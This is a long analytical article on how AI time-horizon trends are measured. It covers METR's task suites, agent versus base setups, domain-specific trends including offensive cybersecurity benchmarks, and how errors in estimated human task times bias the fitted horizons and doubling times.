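We can estimate how much such a mismatch would matter. Suppose the early models' horizons would be four times shorter if agentic tasks of a few seconds existed to measure them. The rise from GPT-2 to o1 would then take about twelve doublings instead of ten, and the doubling time, calculated from the two end points, would fall from 212 days to about 177. If the early horizons should instead be four times longer, the doubling time would rise to about 265 days. Either error would matter for a forecast, but horizons would still be doubling in well under a year. A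 harder problem is that, for a model that can't operate tools at all, there may be no length of agentic task at which it succeeds half the time.

Leaving out the easiest tasks can also make a trend too noisy to use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on the long tasks METR paper*, one analysis of a filtered set of tasks projected a date of mid-2039, apparently for a one-month horizon. METR's own extrapolation gave late 2028 to early 2031. A commenter from METR suspected that the filter had made the trend much noisier by removing mostly easy tasks, and asked for a 95% interval. Without that interval, the later date is poor evidence of slower progress.

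### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty even within the agentic tasks. Nguyen and Fithian inferred the difficulty of each task in TH1.1 from the results of 26 models. They found that average difficulty for models rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Tasks in that range still differ in difficulty, but their human times are a poor guide to which are harder.

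The flat stretch covers a factor of 15, or nearly four doublings. To show how quickly models can cross it, Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's fitted chance of success at several task lengths against its release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so models reach 50% success on 15-minute tasks soon after they reach it on 4-minute tasks.

The choice of curve most affects six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The choice makes little difference for the strongest models.

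The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the rapid growth of 2024, when the longest horizon rose from about 9 to 39 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption spreads the models' progress evenly across the flat stretch, so its chart tracks ability well there but is a weaker guide to which tasks the models can do. The growth in ability looks real, but a statement such as "GPT-4 has a four-minute horizon" is less reliable.

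There are two possible explanations for the flat stretch, though neither has direct evidence. The first is that overhead takes up much of the time people spend on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25 to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Tasks of different lengths may therefore involve similar amounts of actual work. For example, a 5-minute task with 25% overhead and a 15-minute task with 75% overhead both contain 3.75 minutes of it. The second explanation is that the main obstacle in short agentic tasks is using tools at all, so length begins to matter only once the work is long enough to be hard in itself. This would also fit the abrupt change at one minute.

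### The same problems with and without an agent

Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program, lets researchers vary the setup while keeping the type of problem the same. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted METR-style success curves to attempts on the site's recent problems. They took human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem. For a few models, the data include both a base setup, where the model gives one final answer, and agent setups, where the same model works through a longer loop of planning, retries or checks.

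| Model and setup | Problems | Success rate | 50% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, base | 28 | 58% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, agent | 24 | 79% | 1.44 |
| Grok 4, base | 31 | 46% | 0.33 |
| Grok 4, agent | 24 | 55% | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 Fast, base | 28 | 45% | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 Fast, weakest of four agents | 24 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4 Fast, strongest of four agents | 19 | 89% | 1.73 |

The agent setups lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.6 for GPT-5 and by up to 5.4 for Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4 Fast's gain depends heavily on the agent's design, since its weakest agent added almost nothing. The horizon with its strongest agent is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.82 hours to more than 100.

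Holmes and Schmitt warn that the comparison is not cleanly controlled. The problem sets overlap but are not identical, and the number of attempts varies. The base models could also run code up to 200 times per attempt, so they were doing much more than answering a one-step question. They lacked feedback, whereas the agents could submit several answers and learn whether each was right. That can raise success rates considerably even if the model reasons no better. If Grok 4 Fast had the same 45% chance of solving every problem on each independent try, four tries would raise its success rate to about 91%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so retries would help less, but they could still account for a good part of the gain.

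The comparison does show that changing the setup partway through can distort a trend. Holmes and Schmitt's trend for this collection, which leaves out the agent setups, has a doubling time of about 75 days. At that pace, factors of 2.6 and 5.4 equal a little over three months and about six months of progress. If the older models on a chart had used a base setup and the newer ones an agent, the line would be too steep. METR reduces this risk by using largely the same agent software for all models, although it gave o1 and its preview version different software because they struggled to work as agents.

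### What counts as one long task

A task's length also depends on where one draws its boundaries. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts doesn't count as one long task either, because many people or copies of a model could each search a part. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

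Without this rule, anyone could produce very long horizons from short tasks. A model that solves each one-hour problem with 99.93% probability will solve every problem in a batch of a thousand about half the time. Counting the batch as one task would give the model a thousand-hour horizon, even though it never had to carry anything over from one problem to the next. That horizon would measure reliability on one-hour problems, which is useful to know but has little to do with sustained work.

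Some long tasks pass METR's test but still aren't used to estimate a trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two "cyber ranges", simulated attacks on small company networks that require sustained planning. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its horizon estimates only on a larger collection of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. AISI explains that it left out the ranges because there are only two.

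Adding the ranges would disproportionately affect the newest models. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the regular collection, so the ranges would supply the failures needed to locate the 50% point on its success curve. But that point would then depend on two simulated networks. AISI also sets different token limits, allowing models 2.5 million tokens (the units of text they process) on each regular task and up to 100 million on the ranges, where it finds that more tokens would probably raise performance further.

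## Does the trend hold when each domain is measured separately?

Models don't improve equally fast in every field. If a suite takes its short tasks from one field and its long tasks from another, its time horizon can rise because models became good at the second field, even if they can't do longer tasks in the first. As an invented example, suppose a suite consists of five-minute office tasks and the same number of five-hour programming tasks:

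| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on office tasks, 5 minutes (in the suite) | 90% | 90% |
| Success on office tasks, 5 hours (not in the suite) | 10% | 10% |
| Success on programming tasks, 5 minutes (not in the suite) | 50% | 90% |
| Success on programming tasks, 5 hours (in the suite) | 10% | 50% |
| 50% horizon, suite as built | 39 minutes | 5 hours |
| 50% horizon, office tasks only | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
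| 50% horizon, programming tasks only | 5 minutes | 5 hours |

With only two task lengths, the success curve passes exactly through both success rates. Measured on the whole suite, the horizon rose nearly eightfold, or about three doublings. In office work it didn't change, while in programming it rose sixtyfold, or almost six doublings. The pooled figure is wrong for both fields, and nobody could tell from the results because the suite has no long office tasks and no short programming tasks.

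Task length is partly tied to domain in METR's suite, since most of TH1's tasks between two and four hours were cybersecurity contests. Fitting each domain separately would address this, but it requires tasks of many lengths within each domain.

### METR's comparison of domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study from July 2025, estimates separate trends for science questions, mathematics, coding, computer use and driving. Instead of testing the models again, METR used public scores from existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks for which many frontier models had scores and for which it could obtain some estimate of human time. The quality of those estimates varies widely:

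| Benchmark | Kind of work | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | average of two experts' estimates |
| MATH | contest mathematics | one researcher's timed attempts at 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | contest mathematics | a 180-minute exam divided among its 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
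| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixes | annotators' estimates |
| OSWorld | using a computer through screenshots | length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | using websites | published recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | driving | distance between human interventions, converted to time |
| RLBench | simulated robot tasks | length of demonstrations for 18 tasks |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |

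Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, supplied the times for MATH, Mock AIME and LiveCodeBench. He timed himself on MATH, drew on his experience taking the AIME, and recalled how long programming problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. The doubling times depend less on his overall speed than on the ratio he assumed between solving times for hard and easy problems. If hard LiveCodeBench problems take ten times as long as easy ones, instead of five, the true doubling time is about 30% shorter than the calculated one.

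METR adjusted its usual calculation to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions. For OSWorld, MATH and AIME, it also lengthened the human times to account for failed attempts. On OSWorld, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR divided each time by 0.72. This gives the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until someone succeeded.

Where a benchmark had scores for single tasks or for groups of tasks, such as LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per model, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. For these, METR assumed the average slope on its own task suite, 0.6 per doubling of task length. With this slope, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) fall by a factor of 1.8 whenever task length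 doubles. METR then found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score.

A wrong slope can produce large errors in a model's estimated horizon. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of ten-minute tasks. Its estimated horizon is 127 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but 36 minutes with a slope of 1.2. Too gentle a slope makes the horizon too long for models that score above 50% and too short for models that score below 50%. At exactly 50%, the slope makes no difference. Because older models usually score low and newer ones high, too gentle a slope makes progress look too fast.

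METR tested the approximate method on LiveCodeBench by ignoring the separate results for easy, medium and hard problems and using only the overall scores. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, and the method overestimated both the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and the growth rate. The approximation worked better on METR's own suite, where its horizons were within a factor of two of those from the usual method, and mostly within 25%.

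### Growth rates and levels

Horizons were doubling every two to six months in science questions, contest mathematics and coding. Horizons on METR's own suite have doubled about every four months since 2024, in the middle of that range. On Mock AIME they doubled around every three months, similar to the 75 days that Holmes and Schmitt later found on Project Euler. Computer use improved at a similar pace, but driving was much slower, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

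This is fairly good evidence that the rapid recent growth METR found in time horizons is not a side effect of combining different fields, since time horizons in single fields grow rapidly too. It is weaker evidence about whether the growth will last. METR calculated each benchmark's doubling time over the period when the trend was within that benchmark's range of task lengths. On LiveCodeBench, the assumed times run from 4 to 80 minutes, little more than four doublings, compared with almost sixteen for METR's suite.

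The choice of benchmarks also biases the measured trends towards fast growth. METR points out that people may tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. Benchmark tasks are also usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on them.

Time horizons differ between domains far more than their growth rates do. Horizons in science, mathematics and coding were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. In computer use, as of March 2025, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, or at most a few minutes. If horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the domain with shorter horizons trails the other by a fixed time. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, to close, and METR accordingly describes computer use as about two years behind.

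Neither computer-use figure is precise. OSWorld is the only benchmark of its kind in the study, and METR had to assume its slope. The benchmark's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined. A model that can't click accurately will fail even short tasks, and could improve quickly once developers fix that one weakness. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the low scores on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure as text.

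The gap between driving and the other domains would widen each year, because a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for driving. But the driving estimate covers only successive versions of Tesla's driver-assistance software, and it uses data from drivers who may switch the software on only in easy conditions. METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead.

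The driving horizon also measures only how often the self-driving system fails, whereas METR's long software tasks often require keeping track of a complicated piece of work. METR treated an hour without human intervention as success at an hour-long task, and assumed that the system is equally likely to fail at any moment. If failures occur every m minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/m), which reaches 50% at t = m · ln 2. A longer horizon therefore means fewer failures per mile.

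### Three estimates for cybersecurity

Several groups have estimated time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters ran nine models once on each of 552 tasks and estimated the trend from seven of them. He found that horizons doubled about every five months and that the best models had a horizon of six minutes.

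Peters estimated the times for most tasks with the help of an AI model. Only the 40 tasks from CyBench, a collection of contest problems, had times from real competitions, based on how long the first team took to solve each one. Such teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR timed, which would make the horizons shorter. All the longer tasks also came from "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors search for a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. In a later note, Peters wrote that these contests represent only a small part of real offensive work and announced a new version with more kinds of task, repeated runs and professional time estimates.

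Lyptus Research, a group that Peters founded, published that version in April 2026. It used seven benchmarks, including two built from vulnerabilities in real software, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, and horizons of a little over three hours for the best models.

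The third estimate comes from AISI, which uses its own suite of self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. The designs differ in ways that affect the comparison:

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552 | 291 | total not given; six of 8 hours or more |
| Human times | mostly AI-assisted estimates | estimates calibrated by ten professionals | experts' times, partly estimated |
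| Models | 7 in the trend | 15 tested | a "small number" in the trend |
| Success rate at the horizon | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Doubling time | about 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

AISI doesn't say how many tasks its trend uses, but in a separate comparison it reports results on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, which gives some idea of the suite's size.

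The figures since 2019 disagree most, although both come from studies that Peters started. Much of the difference comes from the early models. Extrapolating back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025, at one doubling every five months, gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, well below Peters's shortest task, which is half a second long. Lyptus estimated 30 seconds for GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

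GPT-2's starting point also accounts for much of the gap between Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months and METR's six-year doubling time of 6.4 months (196 days). Going from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours takes about 8.5 doublings. If GPT-2 had started at three seconds, roughly its horizon on METR's suite, reaching 3.1 hours would take almost 12 doublings, and the doubling time would fall to about seven months. The slower long-run growth in cybersecurity may therefore be due more to the short tasks used to measure GPT-2 than to slower progress at hacking.

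Because of those short tasks, the composition effect also appears within a single domain. Peters and Lyptus both used CyBashBench and NL2Bash, in which a model turns plain-language instructions into terminal commands that take people seconds or a few minutes. Peters acknowledges that NL2Bash is less specific to cybersecurity. The long tasks require models to explore a system, try an attack and react to the result. A trend that starts in 2019 combines both kinds of task, while a trend that starts in 2024 depends less on the short ones.

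The recent figures are much closer together. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months implies 4.3-fold growth a year, and AISI's 4.7 months implies 5.9-fold growth. The best comparison with software comes from AISI, which recalculated METR's trend at the same 80% success rate over roughly the same period and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. This suggests that cybersecurity and software capabilities are improving at similar rates. The studies are not independent, though, because they test many of the same models and METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

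In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth a year, less than half the growth implied by its February 2026 estimate. The two estimates may cover different periods. The February one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. AISI doesn't give a starting date for the November one. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

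Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came out well above both of AISI's trends. AISI can't yet tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are a one-off jump. It also can't measure either model well with its task suite, because the tasks are too easy. The longest takes 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* supports part of this finding with an index that doesn't use human times. The index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. The jump therefore doesn't come only from AISI's six longest tasks or their estimated lengths, although the jump is less clear for GPT-5.5.

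Lyptus is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Its longest measured horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use five times as many tokens. In Lyptus Research's 2026 funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Peters wrote that larger token budgets would certainly saturate the dataset. He also warned that such results can overstate what models can do, because attacking an organisation whose staff are defending it is very different from solving an isolated task.

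### Where longer tasks are barely harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are clearly harder for models. METR left out a benchmark if doubling the task length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28 for more than half the models. Video-MME failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

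This rule keeps meaningless horizons out of the study, but it also means that the claim of exponential growth in every domain covers only domains where task length predicts difficulty. That may exclude much ordinary work.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on about 12,000 examples of 6,648 work tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. People with relevant job experience estimated how long each example would take and rated the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 9. 60% of answers were rated 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits.

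Mertens and colleagues found that a task ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get an acceptable answer. This decline has a slope of 0.27, a quarter of the 1.08 slope in METR's data on the same scale. In half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare support, there was no statistically significant relation between task length and success.

Because the curve is so flat, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In the fit for all models together, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is about three seconds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's suite, the two horizons differed by a factor of only about four.

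The horizon also becomes very sensitive to small changes in the data. Clark quotes an earlier version of the study, with fewer tasks, in which frontier models in the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. For the same quarter, the July version reports a 60% success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours. With its slope of 0.27, that implies a 50% horizon of roughly 45 hours. The July horizon is more than ten times as long as the earlier one, although the two versions' success rates on tasks of three to four hours differ by only about eight percentage points.

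A flat slope also shortens the doubling time. Suppose newer models raise the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by δ a year at every task length. If the log-odds fall by s for every tenfold increase in length, then

doubling time in years = s · log₁₀ 2 / δ

Mertens and colleagues report that time horizons double every 2.7 months. If success rates fell as steeply with task length as they do in METR's data, the same yearly gain in success rate would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The 2.7-month figure is therefore not evidence that models are improving faster at ordinary work than at software. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed task length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most job families.

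The same problem affects comparisons of horizon levels between domains. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. If tasks in both families had the same lengths and followed the overall slope, this 19-point gap would correspond to a roughly thousandfold difference in horizon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, but part of such a range could come from flat success curves, where much smaller differences in success rate produce large differences in horizon.

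Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curves are so much flatter than METR's. Errors in the estimated task times flatten a curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowers its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. They think the main reason may be the kind of work, since METR's tasks usually have definite right answers and theirs often don't.

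The field of work can't be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as management. The task format probably matters too. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. In METR's longer tasks, models have to find information, use tools and recover from their own mistakes, so they have more chances to fail as tasks get longer.

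## How much rests on human times that were estimated rather than measured?

Some of METR's human task times come from several people's timed attempts, and others from a researcher's judgement. Both kinds contain errors, but METR's success curves treat every time as exactly known. Estimated times are most common among the longest tasks, which the newest models' horizons depend on.

### From timed attempts to a human time

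The human time for a measured HCAST task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours. METR recorded people's screens to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others.

The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the original time-horizon paper, uses 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on HCAST tasks. It excludes failures and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI tools. That leaves an average of fewer than four successful attempts for each of the 76 measured HCAST tasks.

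Researchers estimated the remaining times, sometimes with advice from an expert. Kwa and colleagues based these estimates partly on informal test runs, which didn't follow the rules for timed attempts, and partly on the times of similar tasks. They count the times for 21 of the 169 tasks as estimated, or about one in eight.

Estimated times are much more common among long tasks. In TH1, people had made timed attempts at 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR noted when it released TH1.1 that this was true of only 5 of the 31 such tasks in the new suite. The other 26 outnumber all the tasks with estimated times in the original paper.

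Even those five are probably not measured in the usual sense. TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks, and Kwa and colleagues list six with human attempts in TH1, which matches the number of measured long tasks in each suite. METR set the human time for every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so if these are the same tasks, no task of eight hours or more has a human time based on how long people took to succeed.

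Like METR, AISI relies partly on estimated human times. It has timed attempts for just over a third of its cyber tasks, and only a few timed attempts for the six longest.

### Refitting on measured tasks

The most direct check is to drop the estimated tasks, refit the success curves and the trend, and compare the results. Kwa and colleagues (2025) did something close to this by keeping only tasks with at least two timed attempts, which excludes every estimated task. They used the best time on each task as its human time in one version and the worst time in another. They found their results largely robust to a list of changes that included these two, but did not report separate doubling times for them.

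Using the best or the worst time should change the level of the horizons much more than the doubling time. If individual times vary as much as METR later found, the best of four attempts is typically a bit less than half the geometric mean, and the worst a bit more than twice it. As long as short and long tasks have a similar number of attempts, this is close to a constant factor, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Removing the tasks with estimated times is therefore the more informative part of the check.

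Removing those tasks was also a much easier test for the trend in early 2025 than it would be for models with horizons of many hours. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has only an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so removing some of the longest tasks removes failures that the curve already predicts. METR varied many other choices in its March 2026 review but did not include a refit using only tasks with measured human times.

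Such a refit would now be difficult to interpret. The measured tasks of eight hours or more would probably be the five RE-Bench problems, which Claude Opus 4.6 solves almost every time. Without failures on longer tasks, little in the data would pull the model's fitted success curve down to 50%, so its estimated horizon might well rise. That rise would reflect Opus 4.6's skill at RE-Bench more than the quality of METR's estimates. If an analyst also left out the public tasks, the suite would have no tasks of eight hours or more.

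Refitting on only the tasks with measured human times also removes some of the tasks that people found hardest, because METR estimates some times when everyone who tried the task failed. If the horizons changed, the cause could be the removal of errors in the human times or the removal of unusually difficult tasks, and we couldn't tell which from the refit alone.

### How far off the times are

METR kept the estimated tasks and measured how large the errors in the recorded times are. It assumed that each recorded time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so a recorded time is as likely to be twice the true length as half of it.

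METR measured the spread of timed attempts by comparing different people's successful times on the same task. For estimates, it used tasks that were estimated first and later completed successfully. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

On the scale of natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for one estimate. Averaging n attempts divides the first figure by √n:

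| Basis of the human time | Standard deviation (log scale) | 80% of times lie within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 |

A task counts as measured even if only one person completed it, but a single timed attempt is only moderately better than an estimate. Most of the advantage of measured tasks comes from having several attempts.

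The figure for estimates may understate their error on the tasks that matter most. METR could check an estimate only if someone later completed the task. Completion times may be harder to estimate for tasks that nobody attempted or that everyone who tried failed to complete.

### Why random errors affect the newest models most

Random errors in the estimated times make a model's fitted success curve too flat, rather than simply canceling out, because they mix tasks of different lengths. Suppose ten tasks each actually take people eight hours, and researchers estimate the time for each one. On average, one estimate will be above 31 hours and another below about two hours. A model that completes half of such tasks will then seem surprisingly good at 31-hour work and surprisingly bad at two-hour work.

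Errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short. With a true slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. By a standard approximation, errors as large as those in METR's estimates reduce the fitted slope to about 0.84 and shorten the 80% horizon by about 24%, if the 50% horizon stays the same. With four timed attempts on every task, the 80% horizon would be only about 4% too short. METR's suite mixes tasks with estimated and measured times, and METR suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though it can't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

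When a model's 50% horizon falls in the middle of the suite's range, errors in the estimated times mostly cancel out, because about as many nearby tasks have times that are too long as too short. At the top of the range, a task recorded at 25 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose time was overestimated than a longer task whose time was underestimated, because the suite has few or no longer tasks. The longest recorded times are therefore too long on average, even if researchers don't generally overestimate, and models that complete some of these tasks get horizons that are too long.

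The problem with estimated human times was hard to see in 2025, when no model's horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of people's times and recalculated when models would reach a one-month horizon. Most of the uncertainty in that date came from the limited sample of tasks and runs.

### Capping tasks at eight hours

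To test whether the human times for long tasks were overestimated, METR first capped all human times at eight hours. METR considers this cap conservative because it has good reason to believe that several tasks take at least that long. The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

At a doubling time of 131 days, a reduction of that size equals 20 to 30 days of progress. Some of the reduction would occur even if all the original times were correct, because shortening tasks automatically lowers the horizon.

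Some models still had horizons above eight hours after the cap. METR takes this as a sign that the long horizons aren't caused by gross overestimates of the longest tasks. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a horizon above eight hours now depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task in the data. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a recorded time of six hours for a task that really takes two.

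### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR's other test, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), deals with errors at every length. Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more errors of the same kind and observe how the horizon responds. METR then assumes that removing errors would have the opposite effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the size of the existing errors, using the spreads in the table above. METR treats the one-step SWAA questions as free of error, since they hardly affect the results of interest.
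2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, where λ = 1 adds as much variance as the times already contain. Create 200 copies of the data with randomly altered human times, and estimate the horizon in each.
3. Repeat this for several values of λ, and fit the relation: horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = exp(c · λ).
4. Extend the relation to λ = −1, where the existing noise would be gone. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon multiplied by exp(−c).

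METR's correction for errors in the human times cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This corresponds to c = 0.45, meaning that doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the errors should shorten it by a similar ratio.

Individual results varied widely around the average. When METR added about as much noise as it believes the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change in the horizon to an increase of 150%. If the existing errors had effects in the same range, correcting for them would reduce the horizon by between 0 and 60%, because undoing a 150% increase takes a 60% reduction. METR says it cannot rule out any reduction in that range, and its rough central figure for frontier models is 30%.

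The correction had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so applying it would lower the recent end of the trend rather than the whole line. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. Cutting the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36% removes 0.65 of a doubling, which makes the doubling time between those two models about 9% longer. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 there were only about 1.7 doublings, so the same cut makes the doubling time almost 60% longer. Growth since 2023 is rapid with or without the correction, but claims that it has recently accelerated might depend on it.

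SIMEX also can't correct for errors that all go in the same direction. It assumes that, at every task length, estimates are too long as often as they are too short. If researchers tended to overestimate tasks, especially day-long ones, the corrected horizon would still be too long. Testing for that requires people to attempt the long tasks. METR also ran the correction with other success curves, and their horizons were more similar after the correction than before it.

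### SWE-bench Verified and a length-dependent error

The error in estimated human times can depend on task length, as it does in SWE-bench Verified. The times assigned to its bug fixes were about eight times too short for the easiest band but about right for tasks of one to four hours.

Kwa and colleagues converted each band to a single time, the geometric mean of its two ends, so 15 minutes to an hour became 30 minutes and one to four hours became two hours. The easiest band has no natural lower end. Its assigned time of 3.9 minutes implies a lower end of about one minute, and a lower end of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes. Part of the error for short tasks may therefore come from this conversion, although even 8.7 minutes is far below the 33 minutes that people averaged.

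Kwa and colleagues originally compared the resulting doubling time of around 70 days with 104 days on METR's own tasks, but the current version of their paper uses 143 days. Both versions describe the comparison figure identically, as the doubling time for 2024 models, so the wording doesn't explain why it changed.

A likely explanation is a different choice of models. The current version lists the horizons of six models on both sets of tasks: the November 2023 GPT-4 and five models from 2024. Straight lines through these horizons, using the models' release dates, give the following doubling times:

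| Models in the trend | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2024 | 107 days | 54 days |
| The same five and the November 2023 GPT-4 | 155 days | 70 days |

The earlier published figure of 104 days is close to the result for the five 2024 models, while the later figure of 143 days is closer to the result with GPT-4 included. The comparison shows that adding one model can change a doubling time this much when the trend has only five or six points, though it doesn't prove how either figure arose.

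The published doubling time of 70 days for SWE-bench Verified matches the fit to all six models, so the fairest comparison is with the same models' doubling time on METR's tasks. That is 155 days, more than twice as long. The gap is about as large when only the five 2024 models are included, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4.

Judging by the timed tasks, errors in the human times appear large enough to explain this gap. Between the easiest band and the band of one to four hours, the assigned times rise by a factor of 31, while the times people actually needed rise by a factor of only four. If the error grows smoothly between these points, the ratio between two tasks' assigned times is roughly the ratio between their actual times raised to the power of 2.5. Correcting for that would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170, slightly longer than the 155 days on METR's tasks.

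Because this correction uses only six timed tasks, the close agreement is partly luck. Kwa and colleagues first wrote that they believed the annotators' times caused the shorter doubling time, but they now call this a possible reason. Still, the example shows that a benchmark can have a clear exponential trend and a doubling time that is wrong by a factor of two.

### Contractors and maintainers

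The assigned times on SWE-bench Verified may also apply to a different kind of person than METR's contractors. Annotators were supposed to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas the contractors started without that knowledge. The two times for a task can therefore differ even if both are correct.

METR's experiment with its own software, which found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, gives a clearer view of this difference. Kwa and colleagues report times for both groups on four issues:

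| Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | full score |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | full score, on a slightly different version |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | three quarters of the full score |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | a quarter of the full score |

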